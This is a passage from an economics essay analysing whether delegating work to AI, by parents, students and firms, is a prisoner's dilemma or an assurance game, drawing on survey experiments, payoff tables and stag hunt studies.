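Willingness to pay rose by $1.83 for every ten percentage points of peer use, from about $17 at 20% to about $28 at 80%. Parents might have raised their answers just because they saw four levels in a row, so Bursztyn and colleagues later showed 186 other parents only one level each. These parents were willing to pay an average of $17.98 at 20% and $26.02 at 80%, a somewhat smaller difference.

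The risk information came from the Turkish experiment in which students who had practiced with GPT Base did worse in an exam without it. Parents who read about it became much more pessimistic about what AI does to students' skills. In the first experiment, however, they were willing to pay only 36 cents less than the other parents, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 57% of them said they would prefer that no student be allowed to use AI and that all learn as they did before, compared with 44% of parents who had read only about benefits.

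In the second experiment, by contrast, nobody read about benefits, and the risk information lowered willingness to pay by $4.22. It also weakened the effect of peers, from $2.09 to $1.41 per ten points. A stronger warning in one of the later experiments lowered demand too. In every version, though, parents would still pay more when more teenagers used AI.

The third and fourth experiments found little evidence that parents follow others because they take popularity as a sign of quality. Support for a ban was about the same whether parents imagined 20% or 80% of teenagers using AI. Parents who read that 80% of teenagers in their state used it rated Claude Pro only 0.18 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than parents who read 40%. But the two groups' estimates of actual use differed by only 15 percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest effect.

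In the first experiment, 458 of the 993 parents preferred that no student use AI but let their own teenager use it at least occasionally. When the researchers asked why, about 20% of these parents gave an answer that fits social pressure, such as not wanting the child to fall behind. This was the most common kind of answer, but the category was broad and included parents who thought a teenager should know how to use something so common. Other parents said they allowed AI only outside schoolwork or under supervision, or that they could not control what their child did.

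### What counts as a rat race

Bursztyn and colleagues explain these results with a model. Let x be 1 if a child uses AI and 0 if not, and let X be the share of other children who use it. The parent's payoff, before paying for the AI, is

v(x, X) = s(x, X) + β l(h − δx, H − δX).

The functions s and l are, respectively, how well the child does at school now compared with others and the long-run value of the child's skills. The parent gives that long-run value a weight of β. Without AI, the child would have skill h and students in general would have skill H. Using AI lowers a child's skill by δ. The model's assumptions are that AI improves a child's current results whatever others do, that children without AI fall further behind as more of the others use it, and that a skill is worth more when other people have skills too.

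A parent's willingness to pay is v(1, X) − v(0, X), where X is the current level of peer use, and the parent buys if this is at least the price p. The parent is in a *rat race* if they buy but would prefer that AI did not exist, which means v(0, 0) is at least v(1, X) − p.

When everyone else uses AI, the first condition means that P is at least as high as S, and the second means that R is at least as high as P. Both conditions hold in a prisoner's dilemma and in an assurance game. The definition does not depend on T, the payoff from using AI when nobody else does, so a parent can be in a rat race in either game.

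Suppose that AI is free, and that a child who uses it gets current results worth 1 − X but loses L in the long run, while a child who doesn't use it gets current results worth −5X. The gain from using AI is then 1 + 4X − L.

| Long-run loss (L) | R | T | P | S | Gain from using AI | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −5 | 4X + 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −5 | 4X − 1 | Assurance game, tipping share 25% |

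If 80% of other children use AI, both parents let their child use it, though both would prefer that no child used it. Only the parent in the second row would hold back if enough others did.

Bursztyn and colleagues write that the situation "resembles a prisoner's dilemma". They explain that each parent has an incentive to allow AI when others do, and that "each parent's optimal choice depends on what others do". In a prisoner's dilemma, each player's best choice is the same whatever others do, though the strength of the incentive may vary. Their explanation therefore fits an assurance game at least as well.

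The example also suggests that information about risks could matter even if it doesn't change what parents do now. A parent who comes to believe that L is 2 rather than 0.5 still allows AI at today's level of use, but would now hold back if few others used it. If parents were changing their beliefs in this way, their willingness to pay should have fallen at both 20% and 80% peer use. In the first experiment it fell at neither. The researchers suggest that two effects canceled out: parents learned that AI damages their own child's skills, but also that it damages other children's, which makes skills worth less. The second effect should be weaker when fewer children use AI, so in the simplest version of the model the warning should reduce demand most at 20%. In the second experiment, however, it reduced demand most at 80%.

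The rising willingness to pay counts against a snowdrift game, where it would fall, and against the simplest version of the layoff model, where it would stay the same.

The results are less clear on whether R exceeds P. Among parents who had read only about benefits, 56% did not want a world without student AI, so universal use may not be a dilemma for them. Answers also depend on the kind of AI. In a later experiment with 202 parents, 56% supported banning math solvers that provide answers, but only 39% supported banning a structured tutor, although peer use raised demand for both products by similar amounts. In surveys with different questions, the Institute for Family Studies found that parents favored pausing AI in schools by three to one, while in Child Trends' *Parents Want Schools to Teach Responsible AI* (2026), 57.6% wanted materials on responsible AI use in all classes. A parent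 could hold both views, since a pause can be temporary and students can learn about AI without giving it their schoolwork.

### When nobody else uses AI

None of the paid choices covered peer use below 20%. Extending the trend to zero gives a rough estimate of what parents would pay if no other teenager used AI. The figures below are calculated from the published regressions, except the last row, which uses the two averages from the experiment that showed each parent one level of peer use.

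| What parents read | At 20% peer use | At 80% | Extended to 0% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, benefits only | $17.4 | $28.4 | $13.7 |
| Experiment 1, benefits and risks | $17.0 | $28.0 | $13.4 |
| Experiment 2, neither | $16.2 | $28.8 | $12.0 |
| Experiment 2, risks only | $14.0 | $22.5 | $11.2 |
| One level per parent | $18.0 | $26.0 | $15.3 |

All the estimates at zero are between $11 and $16. Taken at face value, they mean that the average parent would want the subscription even if no other teenager used AI. Parents who also preferred that nobody use it would then be in a prisoner's dilemma.

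Answers to a question at the end of the third experiment point the other way. Bursztyn and colleagues asked 200 parents how likely they would be to let their child use AI tools if no other children in the class did. They report that a majority would not allow it, which is what parents in an assurance game would say. The working paper shows the answers in a chart without stating the percentages. The question was exploratory and had not been preregistered, meaning the researchers had not committed to it in advance. They asked it again in the fourth experiment, but the working paper doesn't report those answers.

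The trend may not be linear below 20% peer use. But for the average in the first experiment to reach zero, it would have to fall by $17 between 20% and 0%, almost five times as fast as between 80% and 20%. That could happen if parents start to worry as soon as a few classmates use AI. The average could also stay high, or even rise, if parents are keen for their child to get ahead of everyone else.

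A more likely explanation is that the average combines parents who value the subscription very differently. Suppose that if no other teenager used AI, 60 of 100 parents would give up nothing for the subscription and 40 would give up $35. The average would be $14, close to the estimate for the first experiment, even though most parents don't want the subscription. If 80% of other teenagers used AI, the 60 might give up $20 and the 40 might give up $40, for an average of $28, which also matches. The method makes this pattern easy to miss because no answer can count for less than zero, so a parent who would pay to keep AI away from their child counts the same as one who doesn't care.

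The existing data could test this explanation. Every parent in the first two experiments gave four amounts, and the anonymized answers are in a public archive. Anyone with access could count how many parents gave zero at 20% and check whether the same parents gave large amounts at 80%. A large group with this pattern would support the assurance reading for those parents. Even then, assurance alone might not be enough, because parents who allow AI regardless could raise the share of users above the others' tipping shares.

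The two results also differ in what was at stake. The question about classmates was hypothetical, and all the parents who answered it had already read about AI's risks and been asked about a ban. Some may have wanted to sound consistent or responsible. The stated amounts could cost parents real money, but for almost everyone only the answer for 80% peer use counted, because more than 70% of parents in every region of the sample except South Dakota said that their teenager used AI. Parents did not know this, however, and thought each of the four levels fairly likely, so they had reason to take all four answers seriously.

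The comparison groups also differed. The amounts depended on how many teenagers in the whole state used AI, whereas the hypothetical question was about the child's class. A teenager in a class without AI still competes for college places with teenagers elsewhere who use it. If parents would hold back despite that competition, the case for an assurance game is stronger. But parents may have assumed that if nobody in the class used AI, the teacher had forbidden it. They may then have said no because they did not want their child to break a rule or be the only one cheating, rather than because they thought the child could keep up without AI.

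Finally, a premium subscription is different from permission to use AI. Most participants already had access to a free plan, so their answers measured the value of more use. A parent who allows free AI may see no reason to pay for it. In *Competition in Generative AI* (Egan, Russel and colleagues, 2026), card records show that about 2.9% of American consumers were paying for a major generative AI service in April 2026. AI use also doesn't always involve delegation. A teenager could use Claude Pro for explanations and still write every essay alone.

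Whether a parent is in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game can also depend on the price. A parent who would rather nobody used AI, and whose willingness to pay matches the average in the first experiment, would pay about 13.7 + 0.183x dollars when x percent of other teenagers use AI.

| Price for three months | The parent buys if |
|---|---|
| $10 | Any share of others use AI, including none |
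| $20 | More than about 34% of others do |
| $60 | Never, since the plan is worth only about $32 even at 100% |

The parent is in a prisoner's dilemma at $10 and an assurance game at $20. At the full price of $60, the parent would not buy even if every other teenager used AI. So the $14 estimate doesn't establish a prisoner's dilemma for the premium plan at full price. It might establish one for free AI, but only if parents value the free plan in the same way.

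### TikTok and Instagram

Some of the same economists had run an experiment on social media, with more than 1,000 American college students, that came closer to testing what people do when others stop. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024), they call it a trap when people use a product but would prefer that it did not exist.

The researchers first asked students who were active users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. They then asked how much each student would need if all other participants at their university had been asked to deactivate theirs for pay. Finally, they asked whether each student would pay, or need to be paid, for all participants, including that student, to deactivate together. They told students that this joint deactivation would go ahead if two thirds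 of the students at the university signed up.

| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Users who need payment to quit alone | 92% | 86% |
| Average payment to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Users who need payment to quit when the other participants have been asked to quit | about 72% | about 69% |
| Average payment in that case | $39 | $37 |
| Users who would pay for everyone to quit, including themselves | 60% | 46% |
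| Average amount users would pay for that | $24 | $6 |

The 2024 paper compares such traps to a prisoner's dilemma. As with the parents, wanting to stay while others stay and wanting everyone to leave would fit either a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. But people's answers about quitting after others have been asked to quit are evidence on whether T exceeds R, because they show whether people still want the product when fewer of their peers use it.

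Most students who used TikTok (72%) would still need payment to quit once the others had been asked to. Since 60% would pay for everyone to quit, at least 32% must belong to both groups. These students would rather that everyone quit, but would want to stay if the others left, as in a prisoner's dilemma. At most 28% could want everyone to quit and also be willing to quit without payment once the others had been asked to, as in an assurance game. So more than half of the TikTok users who wanted everyone to quit were in a prisoner's dilemma. For Instagram, the same calculation puts at least 15% of users in a prisoner's dilemma and at most 31% in an assurance game, so either could be more common.

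These limits assume that students pictured a network with hardly any users left, but some participants might have refused to deactivate, and students outside the study, friends elsewhere and people who make popular videos would all have stayed. If those people had left too, fewer students might have wanted to stay. Students also gave the joint deactivation only about a 45% chance, at least for Instagram. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to join the deactivation study, and they may have differed from other users.

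Students could also have wanted everyone to quit because they disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment with map apps, which should do less harm to people who don't use them. Students placed a clearly positive value on the existence of map apps, so general dislike of digital products probably does not explain the result for social media. In the *American Economic Review* version (2025), the researchers reach the same overall conclusion, that these platforms leave users worse off once the harm to non-users is counted.

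The experiment shows that demand can depend on other people's use and still persist when many of them leave. The average payment fell by 29% for TikTok and 21% for Instagram when others were asked to quit. Parents were willing to pay about 39% less for AI when 20% of peers used it than when 80% did. A person may enjoy videos without any friends on the platform, and a student may value help with an essay even if no classmate gets any. These private benefits make a prisoner's dilemma more likely. Whether they are large enough to create one with AI depends on how people weigh them against lost skill, which has no close counterpart in a four-week break from TikTok.

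### What students believe

Students have their own reasons to use AI, and parents may not know how much they use it. For *More Students Use AI for Homework*, Schwartz and Diliberti (2026) surveyed American students (1,214 of them, according to MeriTalk) for the research organization RAND. The share who used AI for homework rose from 48% in May 2025 to 62% in December, according to CSBA's *Students express mixed feelings on AI use for homework*. Over roughly the same period, the share who said that using AI for schoolwork harms critical thinking rose from 54% to 67%.

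In the December survey, 68% of middle school students were concerned about lost critical thinking, up from 48% in February, as were 65% of high school students, up from 55%. Among college students, the figure was 70% (Education Week, 2026).

Some of this concern comes from students who use AI. Among non-users, 78% believed that AI harms critical thinking. If non-users are the 38% who did not use it for homework, then about 60% of those who did must have believed it too, so more than a third of all students were using AI for homework despite believing that it harms critical thinking.

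The survey doesn't establish that students are in a collective trap. A student may believe that AI weakens critical thinking and still find the saved time worth it. Another may think that it harms other students but not careful users. A third may plan to stop and never do so, which is a problem of self-control that would exist even without classmates. Heather Schwartz of RAND told Education Week that thinking AI does harm "isn't proof" that it does. To identify the game, researchers would also have to ask students whether they would use AI if their classmates did not, and whether they would prefer that nobody use it.

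In a newer RAND survey of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teenagers, parents with higher incomes used AI more and encouraged their teenagers to use it more (Diliberti, 2026, *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*). Some of these parents may be trying to keep up with other families, but others may expect AI to help their children, which would give them reason to allow it even if no one else did.

### Misjudging other people

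If delegation is an assurance game, some people may delegate only because they overestimate how many others do, and accurate information could be enough to stop them.

Accurate information about use would do little to reassure parents of teenagers. Nearly all the parents in the experiments said that their own teenager used AI. The sample may be unusual, since in Pew surveys that Townhall describes, about half of parents said their teenager used it, while 64% of teenagers said they did. If parents underestimate use in their own home, they may also underestimate it in others, and learning the truth would then increase the pressure on them.

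The fourth experiment with parents also shows that such beliefs are hard to change. Parents who read very different figures for use in their state ended up with estimates only 15 points apart. They would probably be even less likely to believe an announcement that hardly anyone uses AI, because they can see that many people do.

People can also misjudge what others approve of. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Social Pressure Drives Parents to Adopt AI that May Harm Students* (2025) describes an earlier study by Bursztyn and other colleagues in Saudi Arabia, where men customarily decide whether the women in their family may work outside the home. Most men privately thought women should be allowed to, but believed other men disagreed. Men who learned the truth became more open to letting women in their family work.

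Parents who would prefer a school without AI might also be surprised to learn that about half of other parents agree. But acting alone carries a different risk for them than it did for Saudi men. A Saudi man who feared other men's disapproval had less to fear once he knew their real views. A parent who fears that a child will fall behind has just as much to fear after learning that other parents dislike AI, if those parents keep allowing it. Learning this would help only if it led parents to act together, or if the parent had mainly feared looking old-fashioned.

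### Testing the choice at zero

A decisive experiment would have parents make real choices about AI when no other child in the relevant group has it, and also when only a few do, because the present evidence doesn't cover those low levels. Another online survey asking about 0% adoption would not be enough, because no parent would expect that answer to count.

The researchers could instead work with a residential summer course in which students compete for a prize and the organizers control the devices. Before the course, each parent would fill in a table stating whether their child should have AI if none of the other 24 students in the group had it, if one had it, if five had it, and so on up to all 24. Parents would also state how much they would pay for access or, if they preferred to keep AI away, how much they would need to be paid to accept it. The organizers would then assign a different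 level of access to each group and apply one randomly chosen parent's table. The Zurich experiment on conditional cooperation used a similar method so that every answer could have real consequences.

Each parent would also say how much they would pay for a course in which nobody had AI instead of one in which everybody did. Together, the answers would show which game each parent is in.

| If no other child has AI | If all the others have it | Prefers that nobody have it | Reading for this parent |
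|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allow | Yes | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Refuse | Allow | Yes | Assurance game |
| Allow | Refuse | Yes | Snowdrift game |
| Allow | Allow | No | No dilemma |

In some groups, the organizers should announce that AI is allowed and that nobody will learn who has it. If parents refused at zero only when others could find out, they would be avoiding embarrassment rather than showing that their child could do without AI. Some groups should have a tutor that gives hints and others should have a program that writes the answer, because only the program comes close to delegation. Skills would not fade much in a few weeks, so a version lasting a school year would be better, though much harder to control.

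Parents' answers about what they would do if one or two classmates used AI would show how much assurance they need to hold back. A single family could sway a parent who would give in as soon as one classmate has AI.

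## Do firms and professions face the same choice?

Unlike parents, firms compete for customers. If one audit firm dismissed its checkers while the others kept theirs, it could lower its fees and take clients from them, but clients, insurers and courts might make it pay for the errors it missed. Whether T exceeds R depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose that dismissing its checkers saves an audit firm 4 million a year, and that lower fees bring in enough new clients to add another 1 million. Its profit rises from 10 million to 15 million, as long as no serious error comes to light. If such an error costs 50 million in claims and lost clients, and q is the yearly chance of one coming to light, then

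T = 15 − 50q.

A firm that delegates alone gains if q is below 10%. When q is 8%, T is 11 and the firms are in a prisoner's dilemma, but when q is 14%, T is 8 and they are in an assurance game.

The consequences of an error for a firm may also depend on what other firms do. Courts usually compare a professional's work with what competent colleagues would have done, so a firm takes a greater legal risk by skipping a check that everyone else performs than one that the profession has abandoned. This makes the choice more like an assurance game. But common practice is not a complete defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court faulted the owner of two tugs for not equipping them with working radios, although few tugs had them, reasoning that a whole industry can be too slow to take a precaution. A court could apply the same reasoning to a profession that had stopped checking,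 or to a firm that refused to use an AI system that caught more errors than people did.

Some penalties so far have been small. In 2023, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to repay the last installment of a government contract worth about A$440,000, after an academic found false references in a report the firm had partly produced with AI. A large firm could save far more than these penalties by dismissing the people who check its work, though damage to its reputation might cost it more than the penalty.

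### Why firms adopt AI

Executives mostly say they adopt AI to become more efficient. *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 700 American finance executives to rate possible motives. They rated production efficiency and labor productivity among the highest, and cutting labor costs lower. In the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, 65% of businesses that used AI or were considering it gave efficiency or productivity as a main reason, and only 12% gave cost reduction.

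Efficiency is a reason to adopt AI even if no rival does, so it raises T. But nobody asked these executives whether the gain would outweigh a loss of skill or of clients who wanted human checking. "Efficiency" can also include savings on staff, so its lead over cost-cutting is hard to interpret.

Fear of falling behind was more prominent in interviews than in the survey. Only 12% of the British businesses surveyed gave competition as a main reason, but many adopters said in interviews that staying competitive was their primary reason. They believed that most businesses used AI, whereas the survey put the share at 16%. The survey also grouped gaining an advantage over competitors and keeping up with them into one answer, so it cannot distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game.

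Chief executives also admit to this fear. In a survey by IBM (2025), 64% said the risk of falling behind drove them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value. A year earlier, 51% said so in response to a similar question (IBM, 2024). Many of these executives might have waited if their rivals had. But 62% in the 2024 survey said they would take more risk than competitors to keep their edge, which is a motive for moving first. IBM sells AI to such companies, and the question about falling behind covered technology in general.

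Workers compare themselves with colleagues too. *AI skills race driving coworker competition, report finds* (Tilo, 2026) describes a survey by careers site Resume Now in which 39% of workers were concerned about how quickly their colleagues were adapting to AI. If their colleagues slowed down, these workers might relax, or they might take the chance to get ahead.

Anna Tavis, a professor of human capital management at New York University, calls the employers' situation "pretty much a prisoner's dilemma" in Dunham (2026), *AI's slowdown fight isn't just tech's problem, it's every employer's*. She reasons that no company wants to freeze its use of AI alone, since that would be "basically surrender". This means S is below P, which is also true in an assurance game.

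All these surveys measure AI adoption, which need not involve delegation. Among British businesses that used AI, 67% reported significant human input or checking and only 2% reported none. But few of those interviewed had a set procedure for checking. Checking was usually left to whoever had used the AI, so its quality depended on what that person knew.

### How firms respond to rivals

Economists have tested whether firms want more AI when they learn that rivals are using it. In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) studied 3,316 firms in 12 EU countries through the European Central Bank's business survey. Each firm estimated what share of similar firms had invested in AI, both in its own country and in Germany, France and Italy. The researchers then told a random half of the firms the measured shares. Every firm then predicted how many of its peers would invest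 over the next year and how much of its own investment would go to AI.

Most firms had underestimated the share of their domestic peers investing in AI, by 14 percentage points on average. Firms that saw the measured shares planned to devote 10.1% of their investment to AI, compared with 8.3% for the others. The researchers estimate that a firm raises its planned AI share by 0.57 points for each additional percentage point of domestic peers it expects to invest in AI. Expectations about foreign firms had no significant effect.

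So on average, AI became more attractive to these firms as more of their rivals adopted it. Like the parents' rising willingness to pay, this is evidence against a snowdrift game and the simplest layoff model, but it is consistent with both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game.

Firms that saw no figures expected 23.6% of domestic peers to invest and planned an AI share of 8.3%. That planned share fell by 0.57 points for each percentage point fewer peers they expected to invest. If this trend continued, it would reach zero when firms expected about 9% of peers to invest. The trend therefore implies that the average firm would not invest if it expected no peers to, as in an assurance game, whereas the parents' trend implied that they would still pay about $14 if no other teenager used AI.

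This calculation is weak evidence, however. The slope comes from firms that changed their expectations when they saw the figures, and it may be different near zero. Some firms must also have invested when hardly any of their rivals had. Most importantly, a firm may follow its rivals because it takes their investment as a sign that AI works. If no rival invested, it might stay away because it thought AI was useless, not because it wanted everyone to hold back.

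Baumann, Cullen and colleagues tried to separate this learning from competitive pressure. Firms responded more to domestic peers in less concentrated markets (0.80 points) than in more concentrated ones (0.42). This is what one would expect if firms feared competitors, but the 0.80 estimate is statistically weak. Falk and Tsoukalas predict that firms with more rivals automate more, but their prediction is about the number of rivals, not how many of them have adopted AI.

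An earlier experiment with about 3,000 Italian firms produced a different result for AI. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) told half the firms how many competitors used advanced technologies. This information raised the share planning to adopt robots by 6.7 percentage points but had no significant effect on plans for AI, though the experiment could have missed a small effect. The effect on robots was, if anything, larger in more concentrated markets, which suggests that learning played some part.

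*Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff, 2025) found that firms in Germany already using AI cut their prices when they learned how many competitors had adopted it. Firms not yet using it became more optimistic about their business, which is hard to explain by fear alone. The price cuts show that firms pass on some of their savings as rivals adopt AI. If only one firm delegated to AI, it would face no price pressure from other delegators and could keep more of its savings.

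To tell a prisoner's dilemma from an assurance game, a researcher would ask managers what they would do if every competitor were bound by contract to keep its human reviewers. None of these three experiments included that question.

### What buyers will pay for

A lone delegator loses less if its customers don't care whether people did the work. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested this in *Creative destruction* with 1,025 Americans in a market for simple computer games. Some participants designed games with the help of an AI coding agent, while an AI designed other games by itself. Buyers then stated how much they would pay to play each new game for at least a minute instead of the basic game it came from, under a rule that rewarded truthful answers.

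In the first study, buyers were willing to pay an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for games designed by people. In a later study, the AI's games also beat those of professionals from creative industries. Across the studies, buyers would pay 6.8 cents more for the AI's games when they did not know who had designed a game, and 6.0 cents more when they did. The gap between those two figures could easily be due to chance. Buyers who were not told who had designed the games could not guess which ones people had designed.

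When people pay nothing, however, they appear to favor human work. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many experiments in which people rated the same work lower when told a machine had made it. Those ratings may be sincere, but they do not show that a firm could charge enough to cover the cost of human workers.

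The games market is a poor guide to auditing in one respect. A player can tell within a minute whether a game is fun, and a bad game does little harm. A client can't judge an audit that quickly, and pays for it partly to avoid a rare and expensive mistake. The client might therefore not care whether AI drafts the report but still insist that a person check it.

Tax software offers some evidence of demand for human checking. Intuit, which makes TurboTax, charges more for a version in which a tax expert reviews the customer's return before filing, though customers who buy it may also want advice or reassurance. If an accounting firm lost such customers by giving up human checks, its T would fall. But customers could leave for that reason only if they found out, and Intuit's sales don't show how much they would pay for checking if every other firm had stopped.

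### Who trains the juniors

An audit firm that trains a junior pays for years of supervision, after which any rival can hire her away. Suppose a trained checker is worth 50 to the firm that employs her, and each firm needs one. A firm can train a junior, or wait and poach a trained checker from a rival at a cost of 15 in recruiters' fees and higher pay. Training costs 20, but the junior does routine work worth 10 while she learns, so the net cost is 10. If AI takes over the routine work, the net cost rises to 20.

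| Net cost of training | All train (R) | One poaches, the others train (T) | Nobody trains (P) | One trains alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 35 | 0 | −10 | Assurance game |
| 20 | 30 | 35 | 0 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma |

A firm that trains a checker keeps her if all the other firms train their own, because then nobody needs to poach. If it is the only firm that trains one, all its rivals bid for her, and it loses both her and the money it spent training her.

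Less poaching is not enough to make this an assurance game. A firm that expected all its rivals to train would still prefer to poach if that were cheaper than training. Poaching might also be easier, because there would be more trained people to choose from. In the example, T exceeds R whenever poaching costs less than the net cost of training.

Even with a net cost of 10, the assurance game is fragile. Let x be the share of rivals that poach. If each poacher takes one checker, a firm that trains loses its own with probability x/(1 − x), as long as x is no more than half. Training then pays

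40 − 50x/(1 − x).

This falls below 35, the payoff from poaching, once x exceeds about 9%.

In *Why Do Firms Train?* (1998), Daron Acemoglu and Jörn-Steffen Pischke modeled employers who know their own workers' abilities better than other firms do. Other firms hesitate to bid for workers they know little about, so an employer can profit from training even if the skills are useful elsewhere. The model can have two equilibria, one with few resignations and much training, and another with many resignations and little training. Acemoglu and Pischke found some support for the model's predictions in German data.

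AI could move a profession from the first row of the table to the second. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) describes an unwritten bargain in which juniors exchange their labor for training and the prospect of promotion. AI threatens this bargain because it lets seniors do more without juniors.

Firms could lower the cost again by giving juniors different work. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) suggests a call-center career path in which juniors learn by supervising and correcting AI. It leaves open whether firms will pay for such changes or hire fewer juniors and hope to find experienced people elsewhere. Firms that choose the latter are relying on their rivals to train those people.

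Some employers still see reasons to hire and train. In an experiment reported in *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026), managers were 0.54 points less willing, on a five-point scale, to use AI instead of hiring a junior when the tasks required judgment. Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, told German tax advisers how much of their work machines could do. The advisers did not change their short-run hiring plans and intended to provide more training. Neither result shows what these employers would do if they could count on rivals to train enough people for everyone.

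Actual hiring looks less encouraging, at least in the United States. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen studied payroll records from ADP. After generative AI spread in late 2022, employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to it, such as software development and customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed work, even after the researchers controlled for firm-wide shocks. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held up.

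*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, compares American firms that adopted generative AI with firms that did not. Junior employment fell at adopters relative to the other firms, mainly because adopters hired fewer juniors. This could mean that adopters were leaving training to their rivals, or simply that they needed fewer juniors.

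Executives report much smaller effects on employment as a whole. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, and about nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment at their firm over the previous three years. They expected it to cut employment by an average of 0.7% over the next three. Junior hiring can fall without much change in total employment, especially if firms keep the staff they already have. But junior hiring can also fall because of high interest rates or earlier overhiring, and even a fall caused by AI would be compatible with either game.

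### Manual flying and navigation by the stars

Airline pilots still practice flying by hand, although autopilots handle most of a typical flight. Airlines have their own reason to want this practice, since a crash can ruin them, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also pushed for it. In January 2013, it issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to give pilots more opportunities to fly manually. A rule later that year required simulator training in hand-flown maneuvers, such as slow flight and recovery from an upset, and gave airlines until March 2019 to comply. Congress had demanded better training after a 2009 crash near Buffalo, New York, in which the captain responded wrongly to a stall warning and 50 people died.

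The rule ensures a minimum of practice at every airline, so no American competitor can save money by skipping it. Beyond that minimum, practice depends more on company policy and on the pilots. In 2016, the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA could not adequately assess whether pilots were maintaining their manual skills. The case shows that a regulator can require practice, but it doesn't establish whether airlines would be in a prisoner's dilemma without the rule. Some might keep training because they bear so much of the cost of a crash.

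The US Naval Academy largely stopped teaching celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) in the late 1990s, when satellite navigation had made it seem unnecessary. It resumed in 2015, amid concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite system. No outside regulator forced the Navy to do this, and it did not need to know whether other navies would do the same. Its own interest was enough, because it would bear the loss if its ships could not find their way, although it took more than a decade to act.

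The Navy also trains its own officers and has no domestic rival that could undercut it by skipping the lessons. Merchant shipping is closer to auditing, because many companies compete on cost and hire officers whom others trained. An international convention on seafarers' training requires its deck officers to be able to fix a ship's position by the stars. As with the hockey helmets, only repealing the rule would show whether shipping companies would keep the skill without it.

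## If it is an assurance game, is assurance enough?

Even in an assurance game, an audit firm has to choose before it knows what the others will do, and it loses money if it keeps its checkers and the others delegate. Firms may therefore delegate even though they all know they would be better off if every firm kept its checkers.

### The safer choice

With the payoffs R = 10, T = 8, P = 6 and S = 3, the tipping share is 40%. A firm with a single rival should therefore keep only if it thinks the rival is more than 60% likely to keep. If it has no idea what the rival will do, and so puts that chance at 50%, it expects 6.5 million from keeping and 7 million from delegating.

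The economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called the choice that is better when a firm is 50% confident its rival will keep *risk-dominant*. Two identical firms can find it by comparing the costs of two mistakes. A firm loses R − T, or 2 million, if it delegates when its rival keeps, and P − S, or 3 million, if it keeps when its rival delegates. The second mistake costs more, so delegating is risk-dominant. The confidence a firm needs before it keeps is the second cost divided by the sum of the two, or 3/5.

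Protecting lone keepers would lower that figure. If a fund covered half of a lone keeper's loss, S would rise from 3 to 4.5, and a firm would need to be only 43% sure that its rival would keep. If both firms kept, the fund would pay out nothing.

In their 1988 book, Harsanyi and Selten gave higher payoffs priority over risk dominance. They expected rational players in a game like this one to choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone, which here is the one where both firms keep. Harsanyi later changed his mind and relied on risk dominance alone, as Charness (2000) notes in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*.

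### Stag hunts in the laboratory

Real people follow neither rule consistently. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combines data on 970 participants from eight earlier stag hunt experiments and reports a new experiment. In its main version, 70 students at Brown University played 16 different stag hunts at once, for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. Two stag hunters always got 90 points each, and two hare hunters got 60 each. The other two payoffs varied between games, which changed how confident a student had to be that their partner would hunt stag before hunting stag was the better choice. The table shows six of the 16 games.

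| Confidence needed | Hunted stag in the first round | Hunted stag in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 62% | 47% | 20% |
| 55% | 56% | 36% |
| 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 31% | 84% | 96% |

The second row is closest to the audit firms' game, and most students in that row stopped hunting stag. Students generally hunted stag more when they needed less confidence. The first row is an exception, perhaps because a lone stag hunter in that game still got 40 points, twice as many as in the second. In the fourth row, hunting stag was risk-dominant, yet most students had stopped doing it by the end.

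However, when other students played the game in the second row by itself, stag hunting rose with experience to high levels. Dal Bó and colleagues could not fully explain the difference. Making the single game more complicated, with five choices instead of two, didn't reduce stag hunting. In the earlier experiments too, games in which hare was risk-dominant ended with anywhere from nobody to everybody hunting stag. The 60% that an audit firm needs thus makes keeping fragile but doesn't rule it out.

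### Larger groups

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) studied a group version of the stag hunt called the minimum-effort game. Each person chose an effort from 1 to 7. Everyone's earnings rose with the lowest effort in the group, but each person also paid for their own effort. Each person earned $1.30 if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1. Someone who chose 7 while another person chose 1 earned $0.10.

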